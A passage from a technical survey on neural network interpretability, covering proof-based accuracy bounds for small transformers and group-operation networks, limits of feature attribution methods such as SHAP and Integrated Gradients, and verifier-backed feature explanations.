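The third method also uses the observation that the weight a number gets depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. This lets the program bound several parts of the calculation separately, which loses accuracy when the parts depend on the same quantity, as in the interval bounds for the tent function. For example, suppose we want the minimum of −y + (y + z), where y ranges from 0 to 10 and z from 0 to 1. The separate minima are −10 and 0, which add to −10, but the true minimum is 0. An averaging step avoids this loss here by moving the average of the second part over z, which is y + 0.5, into the first part. The two parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their minima, 0.5 and −0.5, add to 0. In the transformers, this step doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

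The advantage over trying every input grows with sequence length. For 20 numbers there are about 10^36 sequences, and trying them all would take about 2^148 operations. The second method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. This bound covers the whole domain but allows errors on up to 11.6% of it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes such proofs as a general test for explanations. The tightness of the limit measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. A good explanation should improve one without making the other worse.

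Small unexplained errors are a serious obstacle to such proofs. The part of the transformer that sets the attention weights is a product of four matrices, and a much simpler matrix approximates the product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but there may be no short explanation of why. The problem could get worse with more layers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof.

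*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used the method to compare competing explanations. Its main networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had studied networks of this type and disagreed about the algorithm. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed and used it to build an idealised version of each network. The real network is right on an input if the idealised network scores the right answer above every other by some margin and each of the real network's scores differs from the idealised score by less than half that margin.

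Wu and colleagues' program must return a valid limit even if the explanation it receives is wrong, so a bad explanation can make the limit weak but not false. With the new explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. They could get no useful limit from the earlier explanations alone. Such a proof is better evidence for an explanation than agreement between outputs, because it depends on the structure that the explanation describes. However, another explanation might give an equally good proof, and the proofs ignore rounding errors.

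*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies similar ideas to networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock. An earlier study had described one layer of such networks by listing its output for every input. That list is accurate but doesn't explain the layer, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes. The 2024 paper treats the layer as approximating an integral, with each ReLU unit contributing something like one of the thin strips that make up the area under a curve. According to Wu and colleagues, this approach can bound the network's error in linear time.

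All of these networks are tiny. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and that the answer depends largely on whether researchers can explain such models accurately.

### Explaining an output by its input features

Feature attribution is a different kind of explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share of the output, without describing the network's internal workings. Two common methods are SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over different sets of other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the input being explained. For both, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, a property called completeness. Both are also linear, so the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.

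Bilodeau and co-authors proved in 2024 that, for model classes that are rich enough, complete and linear attributions can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves away from the explained input. For example, suppose a model has a single feature u between 0 and 1. SHAP gives u the model's output minus its average output. At u = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both the function u and the function 1 − u. The attributions are identical, even though increasing u to 0.6 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

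The same can happen with any other attribution. If the class contains piecewise linear functions with enough pieces, as a class of ReLU networks easily can, we can bend a function up or down just beyond u = 0.5 and compensate elsewhere to keep the average the same. A rule that uses only the attribution must answer "the output rises" with the same probability q for both functions. It is right with probability q for the function that bends up and 1 − q for the one that bends down, so on average it is right half the time.

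The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about the networks that training produces. It also limits only conclusions drawn from the attributions alone. Anyone who can run the model can evaluate it at 0.5 and 0.6 and see whether the output rises. This often takes less computation, because exact attributions can be hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for models that add up a separate neural network for each feature, computing exact SHAP values is #P-complete if the features are continuous, which means it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.

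The theorem doesn't cover the slope of the output at the explained input, because the slope is not a complete attribution. The slope correctly describes the effect of very small changes to the input but can mislead about larger ones. For example, the tent function outputs 0.45 at both x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, but its slope of 1 at x = 0.45 suggests that this increase in x would raise the output by 0.1.

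A verifier can support claims about the whole region instead. De Palma and colleagues study explanations that list some input features and guarantee that the label stays the same as long as those features keep their values, even if all the others change by up to ε. The usual search goes through the features in order. It leaves a feature out of the explanation if the verifier proves that the label can't change when this feature and all those already left out vary together. Otherwise, it adds the feature to the explanation.

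When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, this search lists the feature without evidence that it matters. In an example with nine medical measurements, it listed the sixth, seventh and ninth, but the verifier had found a change of label only for the sixth. De Palma and colleagues put such undecided features in a separate category and let them vary in later checks as well. In the example, the verifier then found label changes for the eighth and ninth features, while the seventh remained undecided.

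They also applied the method to a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units and ε = 0.25. For one image, the usual explanation covered a large part of the picture. The new one contained far fewer pixels, all from a group for which the verifier had found actual label changes, and these pixels suggested how one digit could turn into another.
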